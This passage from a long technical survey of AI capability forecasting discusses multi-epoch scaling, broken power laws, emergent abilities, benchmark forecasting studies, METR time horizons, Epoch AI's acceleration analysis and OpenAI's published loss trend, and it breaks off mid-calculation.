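Hoffmann and colleagues never showed a model the same text twice, so D in their formula means fresh tokens. Under their rule, a model with one trillion parameters needs an estimated 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. A developer who doesn't have enough fresh text has to train on the same text repeatedly.

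In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repetition is worth. With U unique tokens and R extra passes over them, they estimated that

equivalent fresh tokens ≈ U·(1 + 15.4·(1 − e^(−R/15.4))).

Four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, so repetition does little harm at first. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times as much, forty are worth about 15, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. If a developer's supply of text stopped growing, the loss would therefore level off well above the irreducible loss of language, and small runs with plenty of fresh text would not show this limit.

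That formula never treats extra passes as harmful, but a model can start to memorise its text, and its loss on new text then rises. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) examines this effect and looks for the best number of passes over collections of around 100 million tokens. This number falls by a factor of 2.1 when the model is ten times larger, and by 1.4 when there is ten times as much text. In its experiments with limited text, combining the predictions of four separately trained models gave a loss about 0.15 lower than a single model with the same total number of parameters. These experiments are tiny by current standards, so applying the factors to trillions of tokens would be risky.

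The Beam team handles the problem by making its small runs resemble the large one. If the final model will have to repeat scarce text, the team gives the smaller models proportionally less of it, so that they have to repeat it too.

### Curves with breaks

In 2022 Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google argued that researchers should judge a scaling formula by how well it extrapolates rather than by how well it fits. They proposed a formula that allows for the flat start of the curve, where the model is still guessing:

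(error − c)/(s − error)^k = a·n^(−b).

Here s is the error from guessing, c is the floor, and k controls how long the curve stays near s. With k = 0, the formula becomes the ordinary power law with a floor. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), it predicts reasonably well on a wide range of tasks, but its inverse form is a limitation.

Ethan Caballero and colleagues went further in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) and joined several power laws into one smooth curve. With a single break, the formula is

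error = c + a·n^(−b)·(1 + (n/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f).

The exponent is b well below d and b + g well above it. The number f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds a bracket with three more numbers. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* concedes that with enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve, so a good fit alone is not evidence for the formula. The paper's evidence is that the formula also extrapolated accurately and usually needed few breaks.

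The formula can describe a break, but no method of fitting can predict a sharp enough break that lies beyond the data, a limit that Caballero and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that a break adds 0.2 to the exponent and that the data end at a tenth of d. If the change is gradual, with f = 1, the error above the floor is already 1.9% lower there than it would be without the break, and very careful measurements might detect this. If the change is sharp, with f = 0.1, the difference is about two parts in a trillion. When n is ten times d, either break lowers the error above the floor by more than a third. Donner and Hardy's changes of strategy and the physicists' perceptrons posed the same problem.

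### What the fitting choices change

Most scaling studies check their forecasts on one family of models and one large run. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected losses from 485 published models and used them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. Predictions were usually best when the pilot models were close in size to the target model. But random differences in training can give two identical models different losses, so several small pilot models sometimes gave a better forecast than one large one. Forecasts were also considerably more accurate when they used losses recorded during training as well as at the end.

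*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling. Forty-five of them used a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result. Papers reached different conclusions partly because they used different formulas, training set-ups and curve-fitting methods. With the 2022 formula, for example, the choice between adding and averaging changed the recommended amount of data by a factor of three or more. The survey proposes a checklist of what researchers should report.

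Even when a fit is fully documented, other fits may match the data about as well. *Ambiguous Fits* reports this problem in four published ladders of models and describes an algorithm that finds all the near-best fits within a stated range. A forecaster can then report the highest and lowest predictions among them. Reporting both is more honest than reporting a single line, but it still assumes that the formula is right.

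The choice of formula remains open. The 2022 formula treats the penalties for size and data as separate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had used a joint formula in which each affects the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines the joint form with the newer exponents. On one large published grid of training runs, it halved the 2022 formula's error within the fitted range. On runs far outside that range, the two had almost the same error, and a variant of the 2022 formula was more accurate than either. When the formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of the grid, the new formula's error on the distant runs was less than a sixth of the 2022 formula's. All the formulas had an R² above 0.99 on the full grid, so R² was no help in choosing between them.

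These results suggest that forecasters should count all parameters and computation and tune the settings separately for each pilot size, because errors that shrink with scale will otherwise distort the exponent. The fitted curve should include a floor, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that omitting it can easily make the exponent appear less than half its true size. Forecasters should also start the fitting software from many points and check that it has converged. As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* also advises, they should hold back the largest pilot runs and examine the pattern of the misses as well as their size, since a steady drift to one side means that the slope or floor is changing. They should also repeat some runs with different random seeds.

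*Small-Scale Experiments* reports that an earlier survey had judged scaling laws from small models unreliable. The paper found regular laws even for models with a few million parameters, given rigorous tuning, although the laws' forecasts still diverged when extrapolated further.

### Are many orders of magnitude enough?

The usual argument for trusting scaling laws is that they hold over many orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that this range made them influential, because it lets a developer predict a large model's performance from small ones. The relations in Kaplan and colleagues covered eight orders of magnitude in computing power and six in model size, while Moore's speech curves covered less than three in hours of recordings. The argument is strong, because a trend that has held through a millionfold increase is unlikely to end at the next doubling.

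The loss covers a much smaller range than model size. From 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the formula for model size takes the loss from about 6.9 to 2.3, a factor of three. Many smooth curves, with or without a floor, can closely fit a threefold decline. Dataset size also varied by only a little over two orders of magnitude, and the 2020 advice went wrong on data.

Viering and Loog object to this kind of evidence because a straight line doesn't rule out other formulas and a forecast needs checking on points left out of the fit. The record since 2020 supports them. The wrong exponent had an R² of 0.999, and other teams found the errors when they changed the method or trained a model that didn't follow the old rule. GPT-4's loss forecast was checked on held-out data, which answers the second objection for at least one model, but a single point can't rule out other formulas that would also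 have passed through it.

A tested theory of the exponents would give forecasters a reason to expect the line to continue. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer the first theory that predicts the data exponent for modern language models with no adjustable numbers. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. They calculated the exponent from these two properties of the text alone, and it closely matched the measured learning curves on a collection of simple children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles.

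This would answer the question that Hestness and colleagues left open, at least when data is the scarce resource. It also means that the exponent depends on the text, so a developer who changes the mix of training data should expect a different exponent. But power laws also appear with data much simpler than language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained Transformers to predict random walks on networks of points and got power laws that fitted about as well as those for real text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between set-ups, not as a universal theorem. Forecasters have good precedents for extending a scaling law by a factor of ten, as long as the data and the training method stay the same.

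## From loss to benchmark scores, 2020 to 2026

Forecasting what a model will be able to do requires converting its predicted loss into a benchmark score. The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Even when the loss on a task falls smoothly, the score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply.

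### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p^50. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore raises the model's success rate from 0.5% to 60.5%.

The loss on a step is −log(p), so the same relation is

success = e^(−50 × loss per step).

The table assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power halves the loss per step, which is a power law with exponent 0.3.

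| Computing power | Loss per step | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.211 | 81.0% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.105 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.053 | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 97.4% | 26.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 98.7% | 51.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 71.9% |

The loss falls by the same fraction in every row, but the success rate on the whole task barely changes at first and later rises by 20 to 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power. On a test of 500 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly complete none and the second would complete two or three. A forecaster who saw only those two results could hardly predict that a thousand times more computing power would raise the success rate above 50%.

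Measuring success on the individual steps would give earlier warning, but a small error in forecasting p, the success rate per step, becomes a large error for the whole task. If a forecaster expected p to reach 99% and it reached only 98%, the success rate on the task would be 36% instead of 60%. The formula also assumes that the model never goes back to fix a mistake. A model that checks its work can complete long tasks with a much lower p.

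### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which smaller models did no better than chance and a larger one did much better. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. The table gives the scale at which some of them appeared.

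| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

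The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Chinchilla did no better than chance either. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type trained with about five times as much computation as Chinchilla, then scored well above chance, which showed that the earlier flat scores did not reflect a limit of the method.

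These scales can vary between models. Google's LaMDA needed more than five times as much computing power as GPT-3 to do three-digit sums. The curves also have too few points to show how sudden the jumps were. The largest version of GPT-3 used 13 times as much computing power as the second largest.

### Does the scoring rule create the jump?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that these abilities could be a "mirage". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains their view that all-or-nothing scores create apparent jumps, while continuous scores for the same models improve smoothly and predictably. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so each digit acts like one of the 50 steps above. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens can improve smoothly even where its accuracy jumps.

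A question with only one step can also produce a jump. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, a model's underlying score z rises steadily with the logarithm of its scale s,

z = a·log(s) + b,

but the model passes only if z is above a threshold. The result flips from fail to pass at one particular scale. A benchmark averages many questions, so its curve is gradual if their thresholds are spread out and steep if the thresholds are close together.

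Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule as an explanation for the jumps. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only has to pick a category. They also couldn't predict from the improving loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

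Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found stronger evidence that some jumps are real. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in both languages. All three models stayed at chance on these four until their pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2.

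For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. This measure is continuous, but it too began to rise only after the loss fell below a certain level. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the delay, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

The Brier score, a continuous measure that Schaeffer's team had used, did improve before the loss reached the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Du and colleagues objected that a better Brier score does not always mean that the model is better at the task. For example, if a model puts all its probability on one of four options at random, its Brier score averages 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, it is still guessing, but its score improves to 0.75. Whether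 a continuous score shows a jump can therefore depend on which one the researcher picks.

Chance in training matters too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, starting from different random seeds, and tested how well the skill carried over to sums of other lengths. The results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. A chart with one model at each scale could therefore show a jump just because two runs landed in different clusters. Repeating the runs with different seeds would reveal this, but that is rarely affordable for the largest models.

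A practical reply to Schaeffer's team is that users often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and a cyberattack that fails at the last step may do no damage. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but improves smoothly on a finer one should still count as emergent.

Forecasters can leave that definition open. They need a finer score that starts to change before the pass rate does, and knowledge of how the two are related. Both are available for the 50-step task. But on Du and colleagues' exam questions, the probability of the right answer stayed flat for as long as accuracy did, so neither would have given advance warning.

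### Forecasts checked against later models

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) made one of the first detailed forecasts of benchmark scores. GPT-3's developers had published results for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best attainable result, and plotted them against the models' loss. Finnveden extended most of the trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much computing power each loss would require.

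Finnveden forecast that near-perfect scores would take at least about a thousand times more computing power, which would cost around $1 billion at 2020 prices, and that models would more likely than not reach them with 100,000 to a million times more.

Finnveden also found that OpenAI's chart of average performance exaggerated the acceleration for the largest models. Ten of the benchmarks tested arithmetic, where scores had risen suddenly, while the average category had only about 4.5 benchmarks. Giving each category equal weight made the acceleration much less sharp.

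Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) tested S-shaped curves fitted only to the GPT-3 models against the scores of PaLM, a 2022 model trained with about eight times GPT-3's computing power. PaLM was above the curve on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on the curve for common-sense reasoning and reading. It was below the curve for completing passages, working out what pronouns refer to and answering factual questions. Its average score was on trend, but Finnveden gave this little importance because the weighting of the benchmarks was arbitrary. The comparison gave the direction of each miss but not its size.

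PaLM's developers also claimed to have improved their methods, which the forecast had not allowed for. Finnveden therefore judged the result to be below trend, so the forecast had been somewhat too optimistic about what scale alone would achieve. Its estimates of the computing power needed were probably too high, because they relied on the 2020 rule for dividing computing power between model size and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues had just corrected. Finnveden expected models trained by the new rule to reach the same scores with less computing power.

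In 2024 David Owen tested how well computing power predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. He could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, measured how large this difference can be. They related the error rate on a set of tasks to the loss L with the formula

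error = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where ε, k and γ are fitted numbers. From experiments that took a twentieth of the computing power, they then predicted the error rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three different collections of text. The table gives the size of each miss as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Average of 17 tasks |
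|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 82% | 2.9% |

If a model's true error rate were 30%, a miss of 82% would mean a forecast of about 55% or 5%. Averages are easier to predict because the tasks' departures from the trend partly cancel. But the smallest misses in the last column must be partly luck. If 17 tasks each missed independently by 25%, their average would typically be off by about 6%. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest pilot model out of the fit, the miss for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

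They had also kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points or more above chance. This leaves out any ability that appears only in larger models, so the accurate forecasts apply to abilities that small models already had.

Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the scores of the best models available at a given time. They backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, with typical errors of 8 to 20 percentage points. The most accurate method predicted a general capability score from a model's release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that. The least accurate used computing power instead of the release date, and a rating based on users' votes instead of the capability score. Few models are the best of their time, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these results provide little evidence about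 longer forecasts.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools, whereas the best public system using the same model solved 62%. Their predicted date for a 90% score was nearly two years later when they forecast from the simple setup instead of the best public results.

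### How often does a simple law hold?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks on Gadre and colleagues' list. Scores improved smoothly and followed a simple relation to the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

Some of the irregular curves may come from models that had not yet begun to learn the task, since the models were small and 29 of the tasks had failed Gadre and colleagues' test for early progress. The result therefore doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are inherently unpredictable, but a forecaster with only small models would face the same problem.

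Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in setup could reverse a comparison. They tested models trained on either C4 or RedPajama on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. When they measured the loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases.

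They then compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. On a test of common-sense questions, one team's scores rose and fell as scale increased, while the other's followed a clean trend. The teams' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. On another test, one team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Researchers at Apple challenged the idea that test scores are unreliable to forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to computing power C:

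−log(score) = A·C^(−α).

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that random guessing scores zero. The 50-step task in the earlier table follows this formula exactly, because the logarithm of its success rate is −50 times a loss that falls as a power law. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing power.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, with errors from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on mathematical word problems. A more flexible formula with a break had an average error of 2.5 points.

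In a separate comparison, two-step forecasts, which predict loss from computing power and then score from loss, missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points, while the direct formula missed by 1.5. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger misses to errors in the first step that grow in the second. That may be only part of the reason, since the two-step curves also fitted the smaller runs less closely on average.

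OpenAI had made a similar forecast for GPT-4, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power to predict the average logarithm of its pass rate on programming problems. The overall trend was smooth, although performance on some individual problems did not improve steadily.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so it can't predict when a model will start to learn a task. The formula also depends on the training data. Models they trained only on C4, a collection of web text, still improved on general questions but scored at chance on code and mathematics.

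Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of using a fixed formula. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, tested on 66 tasks. Given the scores from the first fifth of a new run and the model's losses on individual tokens, it predicted the remaining scores. Its predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score.

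The network also worked for models with up to 12 billion parameters and for tasks that were not in its training data. It picked the better of two training runs 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the S-shaped curve. It gave a range for each forecast, and the ranges that should have contained 80% of the true scores contained 78%.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Hu and colleagues gave the S-shaped curve a large advantage by supplying the true future loss, but they had fitted the curve to other models and did not adjust it to the new run's early scores. Their main comparison also omitted the simple prediction that the score will stay at its last measured value, a forecast that had beaten every formula over short ranges in the Learning Curve Database.

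| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Tasks | What it forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Average of 17 | Larger runs, 20 times the computing power | Missed by 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Lourie and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 46 | Nothing; checked existing runs | Simple law held on 39% of tasks |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion | 12 | Larger runs, up to 6.7 times the computing power | Missed by 2.0 points |
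| Hu and colleagues | 12 billion | 66 | The last four fifths of a run | Missed by 2.0 points |

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues counted how often a simple law holds across many tasks and setups. Krajewski and colleagues measured how accurate such a law is for popular benchmarks, with a single training method, once a model scores clearly above chance. Their results can both be true, and both teams found that the training data matters. The two average errors of 2.0 points are not comparable, because continuing a run for five times as long is a different problem from training a larger model.

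The studies disagree about whether the loss is a useful intermediate step. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had the same scores, and Gadre and colleagues built their forecasts on the loss. But Krajewski and colleagues found that forecasting scores by way of the loss roughly tripled the error. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the average loss added nothing useful to forecasts based on a model's earlier scores, while the losses on individual tokens accounted for about a tenth of the improvement over the S-shaped curve. The loss seems to summarise progress well when the data and tokens stay the same, but it leaves out information that matters for a particular task.

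It is also unclear whether a formula is good enough. Hu and colleagues argue that existing scaling laws fail because their formulas are too rigid, but they fitted only formulas that convert loss into scores. They did not test Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula, so the two most accurate approaches still need to be compared on the same runs.

### The ceiling of a test

Every benchmark score saturates because no model can get more than 100%, and the real ceiling is often lower. Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, and they offer a version of their formula with a ceiling below 100%.

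The ceiling on a benchmark score plays the same role as the floor in a loss curve, and it is just as hard to estimate in advance. Suppose that faulty questions limit scores on a test to 92%, and that three models, each using ten times the computing power of the last, score 28%, 50% and 68%. A formula with a ceiling of 100% can match these scores to within a point, but it would predict 94% after another thousandfold increase in computing power, when the true score would be 89%.

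S-shaped curves are hard to extrapolate even when the ceiling is known. Finnveden warned that it is difficult to tell when such a curve will start to flatten without many measurements from after that point. The 2020 forecast therefore also used straight lines. Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90% and thought the S-shaped curves were more likely to be too pessimistic.

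When scores are near the maximum, a benchmark also stops distinguishing between models, so a flat curve there doesn't mean the models have stopped improving. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used ratings based on users' votes as one of their general measures. Like chess ratings, these have no maximum, but they compare a model only with others in the same pool.

When models have nearly solved a benchmark, researchers usually turn to a harder one. In 2022 Finnveden expected MMLU and BIG-Bench to be more informative than the nearly solved tests in the original forecast. But current models often score close to chance on a new test, and it is hard to predict from those scores when performance will start to improve.

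## Trends over calendar time and the accelerations of 2024 and 2026

Many public forecasts of AI extrapolate the trend in the best results so far over calendar time. Such a trend can be very steady, but it isn't a scaling law, because the date is a proxy for everything that improves between releases.

Let C be the computing power of a training run, and let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how many times less computing power they need than those of some base year. Then

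loss = c + a·(A·C)^(−b).

If developers increase compute (C) fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency (A) threefold, the product A·C, often called effective compute, grows fifteenfold a year. A developer who increased C fifteenfold a year without better algorithms would produce the same chart. The two cases differ only once budgets stop growing. Effort and time are similarly hard to separate in the cost of solar modules. Reinforcement learning is a further complication because it raises test scores without affecting pretraining loss.

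### Time horizons

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline. One way to write it is

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

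where t is the time a person needs and k sets how steep the decline is. At t = h the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, discusses what it means that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and the model itself may take much less or more time. It would also fail about half the tasks of that length. With k = 1, it would complete a third of the tasks that take people twice as long, and it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take people about 1 hour and 12 minutes.

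The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. It also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's later revision of the figures, only six data points supported that suggestion. The revised figures gave much stronger evidence for it, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or tenfold growth a year.

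Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 7.6 doublings longer. Models would reach that horizon in August 2029 if it doubled every seven months, or in May 2027 if it doubled every 3.5 months.

The 50-step task suggests why a horizon might grow exponentially. If every step has the same small risk of a fatal mistake, the task length a model has a 50% chance of finishing is 0.69/(loss per step) steps, so halving the loss per step doubles the horizon. In that invented example, halving the loss took ten times the computing power. If computing power grows fourfold to sixfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 15 to 20 months, so doubling the horizon every seven months would need other improvements as well.

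Both the faster trend and the limits of the measure caused problems for Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecast. She writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the best horizon in mid-January was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

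That looks like a doubling in about two months, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from five hours, the seven-month trend predicts 6.4 hours after two and a half months, and the 3.5-month trend predicts 8.2. Both values fall inside the interval, so this measurement alone couldn't rule out the old trend. Cotra explains that the test has few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them, and that the best models had nearly saturated the test.

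METR therefore added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a trend measured on checkable tasks may not hold for other work.

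Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks it doesn't. He estimated the best models' horizon at 80% success by converting their scores on a general capability index, and got 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. This was 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). When he matched the models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

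Part of this gap may come from the choice of 80%. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible for any agent, perhaps because it lacks access to some system, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. It applies less to his other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But that finding covers only four months, and the 26.7 hours is a conversion rather than a measurement.

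### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

A line drawn through recent points will often look steeper than one drawn through all of them, so the research group Epoch AI set up a formal comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
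- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

For the mathematics index, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is σ(a_j·(θ_i − b_j)), where σ is an S-shaped function, θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This puts models on a common scale even if they took different tests.

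Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure y, with t as the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + b·t | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Slow acceleration |
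| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Steady acceleration |
| Rising power | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Ever faster progress |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at t₀ |

Reasoning models are those trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024.

Epoch AI backtested each curve with an expanding window, repeating the test each time it added an observation to the early data. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. The broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the major numbered releases.

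On ECI, time horizons and mathematics, a single straight line did clearly worse than curves that allowed a speed-up. The reasoning split did best across the three. It showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning did not focus on WeirdML's setting, where models get five attempts and no outside tools. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

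This is good evidence that something changed on these three measures, but much weaker evidence about what will follow. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split, and they diverge enormously over a few years because one of them reaches infinity. The scored periods were also short. Only four full, non-overlapping six-month stretches fit between the earliest cutoff, January 2024, and publication, and only two fit for WeirdML.

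The best-fitting curve also depends on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models before they existed, so nobody could have used the split in mid-2024 to predict the jump. Donner and Hardy's piecewise curves for human learners had the same limitation. Epoch AI adds that reasoning models arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer, so the dates can't separate the effects of these changes. The three measures that sped up are also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers could train on automatically checked answers, so the measures are less independent than they look.

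### One frontier, several developers

A chart of the best score at each date also mixes developers. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist splits the ECI trend by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend did not accelerate that year. Its slope roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had in 2024. By then Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI, so its trend became the frontier trend.

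Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry doubling its speed twice. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with the research, but nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's in 2024. Nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

The public evidence can't settle how much of the 2026 acceleration was a one-off jump and how much was a steeper slope. METR's evaluators saw internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative, and much of that had several plausible interpretations. METR argued against a one-off jump as the whole explanation. dprkay (2026) redrew the assessment's chart of Anthropic's capability scores in *dprkay's Shortform*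 and showed that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the points quite well. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump raises every later forecast by a fixed amount, whereas the error from a wrong slope grows every year.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761.

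Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses and put the break between them in February 2026. Before it, the loss fell by 0.022 a year, and after it by 0.156, about seven times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model, whose loss was lower still, at 0.732. At the old rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken

0.15/0.022 = 6.8 years,

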